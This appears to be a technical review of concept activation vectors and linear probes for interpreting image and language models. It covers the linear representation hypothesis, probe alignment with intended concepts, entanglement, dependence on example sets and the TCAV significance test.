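| | 24 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 89 |

The probe keeps most of its accuracy with 80 weights instead of 896 to 4,096. In layer 1 of Llama and Qwen, the small probe is even more accurate than the full one, presumably because the full one overfits the training passages. This control can be too strict, since it would miss a concept that lies along a direction of little variation even if a full linear probe could detect it perfectly.

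The last step of the argument, that training produced the linear encoding, requires a comparison with an untrained network. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, and its filters will respond differently to stripes than to a plain wall. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the linear encoding comes from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

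For text, an even simpler baseline is the bag of words. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to the tokens before any layer has combined them. A probe on that average detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so word choice alone comes close to the 92%. A test on 50 stories gives better evidence that the network contributes. Each story has 32 sentences, and ambition occurs in only two of them. The probe's average output on the latest token rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards, while a running average of all tokens did not track the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues concede that the difference between a probe learning a concept and a network encoding it is a matter of degree. None of these controls shows that the vector stands for ambition rather than something that tends to accompany it.

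### The feature, the layer and the examples

Lee and colleagues argue that "linearly represented" has a clear meaning only once someone has specified the network, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. A feature y is then linearly represented if there are weights W and constants b for which

E[loss(W · a(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

Here a(x) is the layer's activation for input x, E is the average over the inputs, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. Unless the researcher sets ε, no result could refute the claim.

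Whether a network appears to encode something linearly can depend on which feature is tested. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% at the fourth layer when distinguishing the stones of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). A stone is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. If "mine or yours" runs along one axis and "Black or White to move" along another, the black stones lie at opposite corners of a square and the white stones at the other two, so no straight line can separate the colours. An outsider would naturally test for black and white, and would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't encode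 the board linearly.

Whether a concept counts as linearly encoded also depends on the unit tested, because a concept can be easier to detect in a whole image than in most of the patches that show it. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token of an image or text along a concept's direction. They called a token clearly positive if it scored higher than 98% of tokens from inputs without the concept. For a set of concepts about surfaces in photographs, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept passed this test, even in the best layer. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a rule for deciding whether a concept occurred anywhere in the image reached an F1 score of 0.83 when it used only the highest-scoring tokens, compared with 0.67 when it averaged over all tokens.

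### Readable, one direction, or always a direction

Researchers often conflate three claims of very different strength. The first is that a concept is linearly readable, meaning that some hyperplane separates the inputs that show it from those that do not. The second is that the concept is a single direction in the feature space, meaning that moving along this direction changes how much of the concept is present and nothing else is needed to describe it. The third, the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, is that every concept the network uses is a direction.

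Days of the week illustrate the difference. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Tuesday at (1, 0). Monday and Wednesday then have a first coordinate of 0.62, and the other four days have smaller ones. The linear rule "first coordinate above 0.8" picks out only Tuesday, and a similar linear rule works for each of the other days. Yet no single direction represents the day of the week. The days form a cycle, but a line that runs in order from Monday to Sunday puts those two adjacent days at opposite ends. Moving forward two days also rotates the circle, and adding the same vector to every day can't reproduce that rotation.

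*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) reports such circles in language models. According to Lee and colleagues, the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other researchers have found numbers arranged along a spiral and, in a recurrent network, the position of a token encoded in concentric layers. These cases refute the claim that every feature is a single direction. But a linear probe can still detect a particular day, such as Tuesday, so they are no objection to using CAVs for yes-or-no concepts.

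The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues think that most of the literature relies on this form. Their searches found 447 new papers that use the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Asking when linearity arises is more informative. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map tends to recover relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, and tends to fail for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

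### The statement by Park and colleagues

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ for every possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to an exponential:

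P(word | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ(word))

Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which the male–female concept could be linear. In the subspace sense, differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) all lie along one direction, γ̄. In the measurement sense, a linear probe on λ gives the log-odds that the next word is the female one. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector λ̄ to λ makes female words more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of male–female, such as whether the next word is English or French.

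The formula for the probabilities connects these senses. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference in brackets is a positive multiple of γ̄, the log-odds are the same multiple of λ · γ̄, the output of a linear probe with weights γ̄. Adding λ̄ to λ raises the log-odds if λ̄ · γ̄ is positive, and leaves the choice between English and French unchanged if the dot product of λ̄ with the direction for that choice is zero. So γ̄ is a decoding direction and λ̄ is an encoding direction, in the terms Doumanoglou and colleagues use for images.

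These two vectors can point in different directions, and the network's outputs don't determine the angles between concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix, and every λ by the transpose of its inverse, changes cosine similarities but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product between concept directions with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They prove that this inner product unifies the three senses, so word pairs alone yield both a probe and a vector for changing the output.

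In LLaMA-2 7B, they found linear representations for concepts including gender, translation and the relation of country to capital, but not for the relation of part to whole. Part of their evidence was that the directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues cite later work that weakens this evidence, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

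The definition applies only to the last layer, just before the model picks a word. It also requires a concept to have two opposite values that single words can express, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness, for example, corresponds to no particular pair of words. Park and colleagues extended the theory in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". Neither the original definition nor the extension implies that the middle layers of an image classifier should represent stripes as a direction.

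### Regions instead of hyperplanes

An image classifier's last step is also linear, but it separates classes, not concepts. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the second-to-last layer, so training pushes the four classes apart with flat boundaries. Nothing pushes striped animals apart from plain ones. Tigers could sit at (0, 0), zebras at (2, 2), lions at (0, 2) and cows at (2, 0). A line can then separate any one class from the other three, but no line can separate the striped tigers and zebras from the plain lions and cows, because each pair is at opposite corners of the square.

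Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore ask for less than a hyperplane. Their smoothness assumption is that nearby points in a crowded part of the feature space should agree on whether the concept is present. To measure nearness they use a kernel κ, a function that is large for close points and small for distant ones. The density of a concept at a point h is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, positive example) − average of κ(h, negative example)

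Suppose κ equals exp(−distance²) and there is one example at each corner. For an animal at (0.2, 0), κ averages 0.48 over the striped corners and 0.03 over the plain ones. The density is the difference, 0.45, so the animal counts as striped. The concept activation region (CAR) is the part of the space where the concept is mostly present. In practice, a kernel SVM determines the region's boundary, which can bend and enclose several separate clusters.

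They compared this classifier with a linear one on three networks: a two-layer network for handwritten digits with concepts such as "loop", a three-layer network for heartbeats, and an Inception-v3 network for 200 bird species with 112 visual attributes. They trained each classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested it on 100 held-out ones. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers. Held-out data also mattered for choosing the kernel, because on the digits one kernel fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse on new ones than the Gaussian kernel they adopted.

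Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated the share of each class's examples that fall inside a concept's region. The correlation between this share and the true share of examples that show the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. The comparison favours regions because the region score estimates how often the concept is present, while the TCAV score estimates how the network's output responds to it.

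The gain in accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concepts that the linear probes missed, but it does not show that the network represents "loop". Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow unambiguously from the class, and deep layers tend to gather each class into a cluster. A classifier that can enclose separate clusters only needs to identify the zeros, sixes, eights and nines to answer correctly about loops. It might do equally well on an arbitrary group of digits, such as 1, 4, 7 and 8. Training the kernel probe on such groups would show how much of the gain is specific to loops.

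A small pilot study supports this worry. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, trained the same kind of region classifier on a three-layer digit network. The classifier recognised clusters an algorithm had found in the activations more accurately than it recognised concepts people had named.

Non-linear probes also have no natural limit on their power. The pixels contain the stripes, so a large enough probe could find them in the input, before the network has processed it. A linear probe is a stricter test and is closer to what the next layer does, since each neuron there starts with a weighted sum. The region a non-linear probe picks out also has no single direction, so it can't supply a CAV.

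In their medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar returned to a linear kernel. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and probed it for the five cancer grades doctors use. The probes were 90 to 100% accurate on held-out patients, so the grades were linearly readable. But a grade follows from two scores the network receives as inputs. Without running the same probe on those inputs, it is hard to tell how much the network contributed.

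### Early detection in Gemma-2-2B

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that some concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, are present in non-linear form many layers before they are linearly accessible. The concepts are the correct next words for five kinds of prompt, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday".

Billa measured linear access with the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. The logit lens takes the activation from an intermediate layer and applies the network's own final step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for each of about 256,000 tokens. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score. For non-linear detection, Billa used a small trained network with 2.4 million weights to add a correction to the activation, then applied the same final step. The table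 shows the first layer (counting from 0) at which each measure passed Billa's threshold.

| Kind of prompt | Non-linear accuracy above 50% | Logit-lens accuracy above 10% | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Geography | 7 | 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Word transformation | 19 | 18 | −1 |
| Analogy | 20 | 17 | −3 |

For sequences, the gap covers 69% of the network's depth. Billa interprets the gap as a stretch in which the network encodes the answer non-linearly. The measurements don't establish that, because the logit lens tries only the weights used to decode the last layer. Layer 7 could encode the answer linearly along other directions, and the lens would not detect it.

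Other results in the same paper suggest that this happens to some extent. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a linear correction for each layer, learned from general text. With this correction, answers became accessible 2 to 5 layers earlier, and accuracy for geography at layer 22 rose from 0.26 to 0.70. Much of what the plain logit lens missed there was therefore linear, although a gap remained.

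Billa also trained ordinary logistic regression probes, which were more than 93% accurate in cross-validation at every layer for all five kinds of prompt. Billa attributes this to the 2,304 dimensions, in which some hyperplane will separate any two groups. That explains a perfect fit to training prompts, but not accuracy on held-out ones. A more likely explanation is that the groups were unequal in size. The probes may have had to tell prompts with one chosen answer from all the others, as in Billa's experiments on changing the output. If so, always answering "other" would be right 88% of the time for arithmetic, 90% for geography and at least 97% for the other three kinds, and the 93% would be weak evidence for linear encoding in the early layers.

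The non-linear figures need a similar check. Billa trained the correcting network on 80% of the prompts, but the formula for its accuracy averages over all of them, including the training prompts. The network has 2.4 million weights and there are only 348 to 831 prompts of each kind, so memorised answers could account for part of the early detection. Training a purely linear correction on the same prompts, and scoring both corrections only on held-out prompts, would show how many of the 18 layers are due to a gap between non-linear and linear encoding.

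## Whether the vector stands for the intended concept

A probe for "horse" can be accurate on held-out pictures without detecting horses. Most photographs of horses also show grass, so a vector that responds to grass will separate them fairly well from photographs of kitchens and streets. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't reveal this, because most of the horse pictures among them show grass too.

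Concept alignment is the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept rather than things that occur with it. This is separate from whether the layer encodes the concept linearly. A layer may encode horses along one direction while the trained probe uses another. A layer that doesn't encode horses at all can still yield an accurate probe if it encodes grass and grass appears mainly in the horse images.

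Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, point out that a probe's accuracy reveals only one kind of failure. Accuracy is low when a layer holds no linearly readable information about the concept, but it stays high when the probe relies on something correlated with the concept. They call a feature a spurious correlation if it helps to predict the concept but isn't causally necessary for it.

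### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on pictures that don't contain the concept, to see how accurate a probe can be without it. The probes used activations from the first block in the last stage of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The concepts were 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, each occurring in at least 150 pictures.

1. Train a logistic regression probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
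2. Run this probe on more pictures without a horse, and keep the ones it mistakes for horse pictures until there are 50.
3. Train a second probe on these 50 false positives, labelled as if they showed horses, against pictures without a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out pictures, 100 with a horse and 100 without.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate and the false-positive probes 74%, while guessing gives 50%. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Vectors for different objects from similar scenes were less alike. "Sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44, and the closest pair, "countertop" and "toilet", reached 0.54.

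The false positives themselves suggest what the probes relied on. Roads and buildings were common among those for "car", and sky seemed to matter for "building". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also removed the false-positive vector's share from the ordinary one:

v_cured = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.62, so subtracting the ordinary vector's component along the other vector removes 0.62², or 38%, of its squared length. For "car", images generated to strongly activate the ordinary vector contained vegetation and stretches of road, while those generated for the reduced vector contained far less of either.

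### Limits of the false-positive test

The experiment shows that 81% accuracy doesn't prove alignment, since a probe can come close to it without any examples of the concept. It leaves open how much of the ordinary vector is context.

Some of the 0.62 comes from using the first probe to select the second probe's training pictures. Even if the first probe had been trained on random labels, the pictures it accepted would lie on the positive side of its boundary, and a second probe trained on them would tend to point the same way. Running the whole procedure on random labels would show how much of the 0.62 comes from this selection.

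A false positive can also share part of the concept. The false positives for "dog" seemed to have features of living animals in common. Fur and four legs belong to the dog itself, unlike the grass around a horse, so a probe that picks them up is partly right.

A harder problem is that the network itself may combine a concept with its usual context. Grass can help a network identify what is in a photograph, so the network might represent horse-like bodies and pasture along a single direction. A probe that finds this direction describes the network correctly, although the direction doesn't match what people mean by "horse". Better example pictures can correct a badly placed vector, but they can't separate two things that the network has merged. To find out which problem is present, one could train and test a probe on pictures of horses on beaches and pastures without horses. If the probe succeeds,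 the layer represents horses and pasture separately, and the ordinary probe missed the distinction.

### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy. One is hard accuracy, the probe's accuracy on test pictures after they replace the backgrounds with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognizes horses by the pasture behind them should fail on a horse pasted into a street.

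The segmentation score uses the fact that a linear probe's output is a sum over the positions of the grid. Each position p contributes

φ(p) = Σ_c v_c(p) a_c(p) + b/49

where c runs over the channels and the constant b is shared equally among the 7 × 7 positions. The segmentation score is the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the concept's outline. The same contributions can be drawn as a heatmap. For "building", the heatmaps often lit up in an upper corner of the picture, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect is a check for sky.

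Robustness measures how little the probe's output moves when a picture changes in a way that leaves the concept in place, such as a horizontal flip, a conversion to grey, added noise or a new background:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δa| / |Δa|

Here Δa is the change in the activation. The score is 1 if the change is perpendicular to the CAV and 0 if it is parallel to it.

They compared several kinds of probe, each in a flattened and a pooled version. They used the classifier, the Pattern-CAV (the difference of class means), and a segmentation probe trained to reproduce the concept's outline position by position. A mixed vector is the average of the classifier's and segmentation probe's vectors. The table gives averages over five runs with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures.

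| Probe | Version | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Flattened | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| | Pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern-CAV | Flattened | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| | Pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | Flattened | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| | Pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
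| Mixed | Flattened | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| | Pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Segmentation probes did best on all three measures of alignment but were the least accurate on ordinary pictures. The pooled mixed vector was the best compromise, as accurate as the pooled classifier on ordinary pictures and slightly more accurate on hard ones. Pooling helped in almost every case. A fifth kind, trained for classification and outlining together, did no better than the plain classifier on the segmentation score or on accuracy for hard pictures.

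No probe did well on hard accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the network rather than the probe, because a horse pasted into a street is unlike anything in the network's training data. Pasting horses onto other pastures would separate the two effects, since those pictures have the same cut edges but the usual context. The segmentation score favours the segmentation probes, which learn from the same kind of outlines. Robustness is informative only for a vector that also detects the concept, because this layer's activations have 100,352 dimensions and a random direction would score about 0.997, more than any probe in the table.

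Increasing the training set from 10 to 250 pictures per side improved the classifier's hard accuracy but not the Pattern-CAV's. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it. This limits the case for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues tested that method by adding and removing the concept while keeping the context the same, but in ordinary photographs the context changes along with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend Pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce and classifiers when there are plenty.

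### Entangled concepts

Photographs of horses don't show what a network has learned to associate with horses. To control this, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built an artificial dataset called Elements. Each image contains four shapes, each with a colour and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network needs all three properties to classify accurately, and the researchers know which properties define each class. They used Elements and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to study CAVs' entanglement with other concepts, dependence on position, and inconsistency between layers.

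To study entanglement, they trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was close to the similarity between two CAVs for "red" computed with different random pictures.

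Entanglement changed which concepts seemed to influence the network's decisions. Nicolson and colleagues measured whether a small step along each vector raised the score for "striped triangles". In the first version, only the steps for stripes and triangles consistently did so. In the second version, the step for red did too, although colour is not part of the class definition. Because the network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used redness, and they call the result for "red" misleading.

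That conclusion goes a little too far. In the second version every red shape is a triangle, so a network that used red as weak evidence for a triangle would never make a mistake on this data. The network also recognises green and blue triangles, so its perfect accuracy shows that it doesn't need red, but it might still use it. The probe has the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues made the example pictures for "red" from combinations that occur in the dataset, so in this version they all show red triangles. These pictures could not separate colour from shape even if the network kept the two perfectly apart. Showing the network red squares would help to settle both questions.

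Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative similarities. The vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it stood for "red, and not blue or green". The effect was weaker in a version with six colours instead of three. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that it would be as clear in natural photographs, where few concepts exclude each other so neatly. In the ImageNet network, the vectors closest to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge next to a path or road.

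One recommended check is to compute the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and see whether they match expectations. When a concept appears to affect the output, the effect may come from another concept entangled with it.

### The negative pictures

A CAV describes a contrast, so changing the negative pictures can change its meaning even if the positive pictures stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues saw this in a ResNet50 they had trained further to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They computed CAVs for signs that doctors look for, including regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). The probes for these signs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images, but 60 to 75% accurate when the negatives were images labelled as lacking the sign.

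In the second set of vectors, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two concepts shared their negative images. They conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after, and that neither set supports conclusions about how the network diagnoses melanoma.

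Vectors for opposite concepts can be similar. Suppose one neuron responds to visible vessels and another to irregularity, and their average activations are (0, 0) for images without vessels, (2, −1) for images with regular vessels, and (2, 1) for images with irregular ones. Subtracting the mean for images without vessels gives the vectors (2, −1) for regular vessels and (2, 1) for irregular ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly reflect the presence of vessels. Subtracting the mean for regular vessels from the mean for irregular ones instead gives (0, 2), which isolates irregularity. The vectors in the melanoma study may therefore mostly represent the presence of a structure, rather than the regularity or irregularity their names suggest. Contrasting irregular structures directly with regular ones would better test whether the network distinguishes them.

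### The example collection

The dataset the examples come from matters as much as the choice of negatives. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts, and the most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of only 0.27. For "sofa" the cosine was −0.01, although both vectors were good at ranking pictures with sofas above pictures without them, scoring 96% on ADE20k and 91% on Pascal.

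Chance in the selection of random pictures is a poor explanation for the difference, because the training sets contained roughly 12,000 and 6,000 pictures. The larger random sets that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend wouldn't remove the difference either, because a CAV's direction depends on where the pictures come from. The two collections differ in how they show a scene as well as in how often each object appears. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms.

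Both vectors may still be well aligned, since each classifier's weights also cancel the distractors in its own collection. One check would be to use the ADE20k vector for "sofa" on Pascal pictures. If it still found the sofas, both vectors would be detecting sofas in different ways. If it failed, at least one would depend on the context in its own collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data, and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They kept their scene classifier's features, reset its last layer, and retrained that layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched the original in 75.7% of cases with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE20k is somewhat closer to the training data, though far from a full match.

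They also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the scenes they are supposed to explain. The median average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that one method used to explain it all scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%.

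This bears on alignment because, if a layer encodes the type of room more clearly than the objects in it, the easiest way for a probe to predict "toilet" is to detect bathrooms. The nearest neighbours of "toilet" in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' network were "countertop", "towel" and "sink", which fits this reading. Comparing the concepts with the scene classes is somewhat unfair to the concepts, however, because the network was trained directly on the scene labels, while the concepts had only a linear probe on features learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. They tested CAVs on only one scene classifier.

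### Position in the image

A flattened CAV for "striped" can actually stand for "striped on the right". To reveal this, Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the vector's weights at each grid position, which they call the spatial norm. A position with a norm near zero has almost no influence on the result.

When pictures from Elements had stripes only on the left or only on the right, the norms were high on that side. The same happened with photographs whose middle or edges were greyed out. With ordinary striped photographs, the norms averaged over 30 vectors were uniform, but each vector had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the random negatives. A single flattened CAV may therefore favour certain places for reasons unrelated to stripes.

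Position-dependent vectors can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". A step along the vector for stripes on the left raised the score for this class, while a step along the vector for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. This difference showed that the network had learned that position matters. In preliminary tests, the effects in a vision transformer also depended on position, but less than in a ResNet-50.

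They recommend mapping a CAV's spatial norms before interpreting it. In the melanoma network, the map for "dark borders" was high only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the probe more accurate but barely evened out the map, so some of the asymmetry seems to come from the network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw traces of the upper-corner pattern even in pooled vectors. Convolutional networks can encode absolute position through the padding at the image's edges, and averaging over the grid doesn't remove this information.

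### The same concept in different layers

Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs from different layers consistent if they have the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activation a₁ of an earlier layer into the activation a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

This is provably possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. Many set negative values to zero between layers, so the same increase in a neuron's value can change its output by different amounts. An increase from 1 to 3 raises the output by 2, one from −1 to 1 raises it by 1, and one from −3 to −1 doesn't change it, so no fixed step in the later layer can match all three.

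Exact consistency is such a strict requirement that failing to meet it provides little information about concepts. The size of the mismatch is more informative. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the two sides of the equation differed less after small steps for a pair of real CAVs than for a CAV paired with a random vector, so the two layers' vectors do have something in common. But a vector optimised to fit the earlier layer's CAV gave a smaller mismatch than the later layer's real CAV, and some error remained even then.

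Nicolson and colleagues speculate that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept. Images generated to activate the "car" vectors showed box-like objects for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. Two accurate probes for "car" may therefore detect different things, which makes it harder to compare the depth at which networks represent a concept.

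A concept's measured effect on the output can also differ between layers. In Elements, every tested layer separated the shape concepts with over 93% accuracy, yet for one class the vector for "cross" had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next. In ResNet-50, the vector for "striped" was over 96% accurate in all the tested layers, but it had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" only in the last one.

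To measure how common this is, they counted the layers in which a concept's effect was above the level for random vectors:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above that level − ½)|

The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 concept-class pairs in ResNet-50, so typically more than nine in ten layers agreed. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ResNet-50, but 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

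They recommend computing CAVs for several layers and being wary of conclusions on which the layers disagree. Probe accuracy doesn't show which layer to trust. In the melanoma network, the vector for "ruler" (a ruler visible in the photograph) seemed to favour a diagnosis of cancer in one layer and to count against it in another, even though the two probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found several late layers of ResNet50 in which a step along the "dog" vector no longer favoured dog breeds over other classes. They attribute this to poor alignment, since concepts generally become easier to separate in later layers.

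## Whether the network's output depends on the concept

A layer can encode a concept that has no effect on a given output. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to stripes and another to grass, and the network computes its zebra score as three times the first neuron's activation. A probe on this layer detects grass perfectly, but adding grass doesn't change the zebra score. The grass neuron may exist because the network uses it to compute the cow score, or because removing it would not have lowered the training loss.

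Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, tested whether the marks that two networks give to spoken English tests depend on concepts such as the speaker's gender. One network, built on the speech recogniser Whisper, uses both the sound and the transcript of the answers. A linear classifier told women from men with 85.0% accuracy using the 2,048 numbers that enter this network's last two layers. They then compared the gender CAV with the direction that raises the predicted mark fastest. They calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two directions are perpendicular and the mark doesn't respond to gender, and got 1.02.

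Both numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Labroo and colleagues measured the 85.0% on the same 1,256 speakers used to train the classifier, and a hyperplane in 2,048 dimensions can separate that many points under any labelling. The 1.02 is about what a random direction would give in a space that large, which fits the claim that the network doesn't use gender. But the measure wasn't very different for proficiency at level B2 or above, a concept the network should use, at 0.93 in the same layer.

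### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

To measure use rather than readability, Kim and colleagues calculate how a class's score responds to a small step along the CAV. The score here is the logit, the raw number for a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. Let a be a photograph's activation in the chosen layer, h(a) the score that the remaining layers compute from it, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The concept sensitivity is

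S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero

The step changes the activation of neuron i by εvᵢ. If the score rises at a rate of gᵢ for each unit of that neuron's activation, the neuron contributes εvᵢgᵢ to the change. Adding up the neurons and dividing by ε gives

S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … = g · v

The list of rates g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Software for training networks already computes gradients, and each photograph needs only one gradient, however many concepts are tested. Gradients usually differ between photographs because the later layers aren't linear.

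The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which S is positive. For example, there might be five zebra photographs, a layer with two neurons and the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 1 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph 5 counts as much as photograph 2, although the step affects photograph 5's zebra score less than a tenth as strongly. Four sensitivities of 0.01 and one of −5 would also give 0.8, even though the step would then lower the zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues mention using the sizes of the sensitivities instead, but they chose the share that are positive because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

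A score near 1 means that the step nearly always raises the class's score, and 0.5 means no consistent effect. A score of 0 can mean that the step lowers the class's score for every photograph or that it has no effect at all, since a change of zero isn't counted as positive.

The choice of vector also affects the measured sensitivity. In the earlier example with two neurons, stripes moved the activation along (1, 0), while the classifier's weights were (1, −1). Suppose a later layer computes a "daylight" score from the second neuron alone, with gradient (0, 1). Adding stripes to a picture doesn't change that score, and the difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, gives −0.71, which wrongly implies that adding stripes lowers the score.

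### What the significance test can exclude

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average of the 500 TCAV scores differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √500)

The significance test includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, here set to 2. At the usual level of 5%, a concept therefore has to pass at 2.5%, which requires a t-statistic of at least about 2.2 in either direction.

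A concept that passes didn't do so because of one lucky draw of random photographs, but its effect may still be tiny. If the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 3.4 and the concept passes easily. The correction also doesn't account for testing many concepts, classes and layers. Among 100 combinations with no real effect, two or three would pass by chance.

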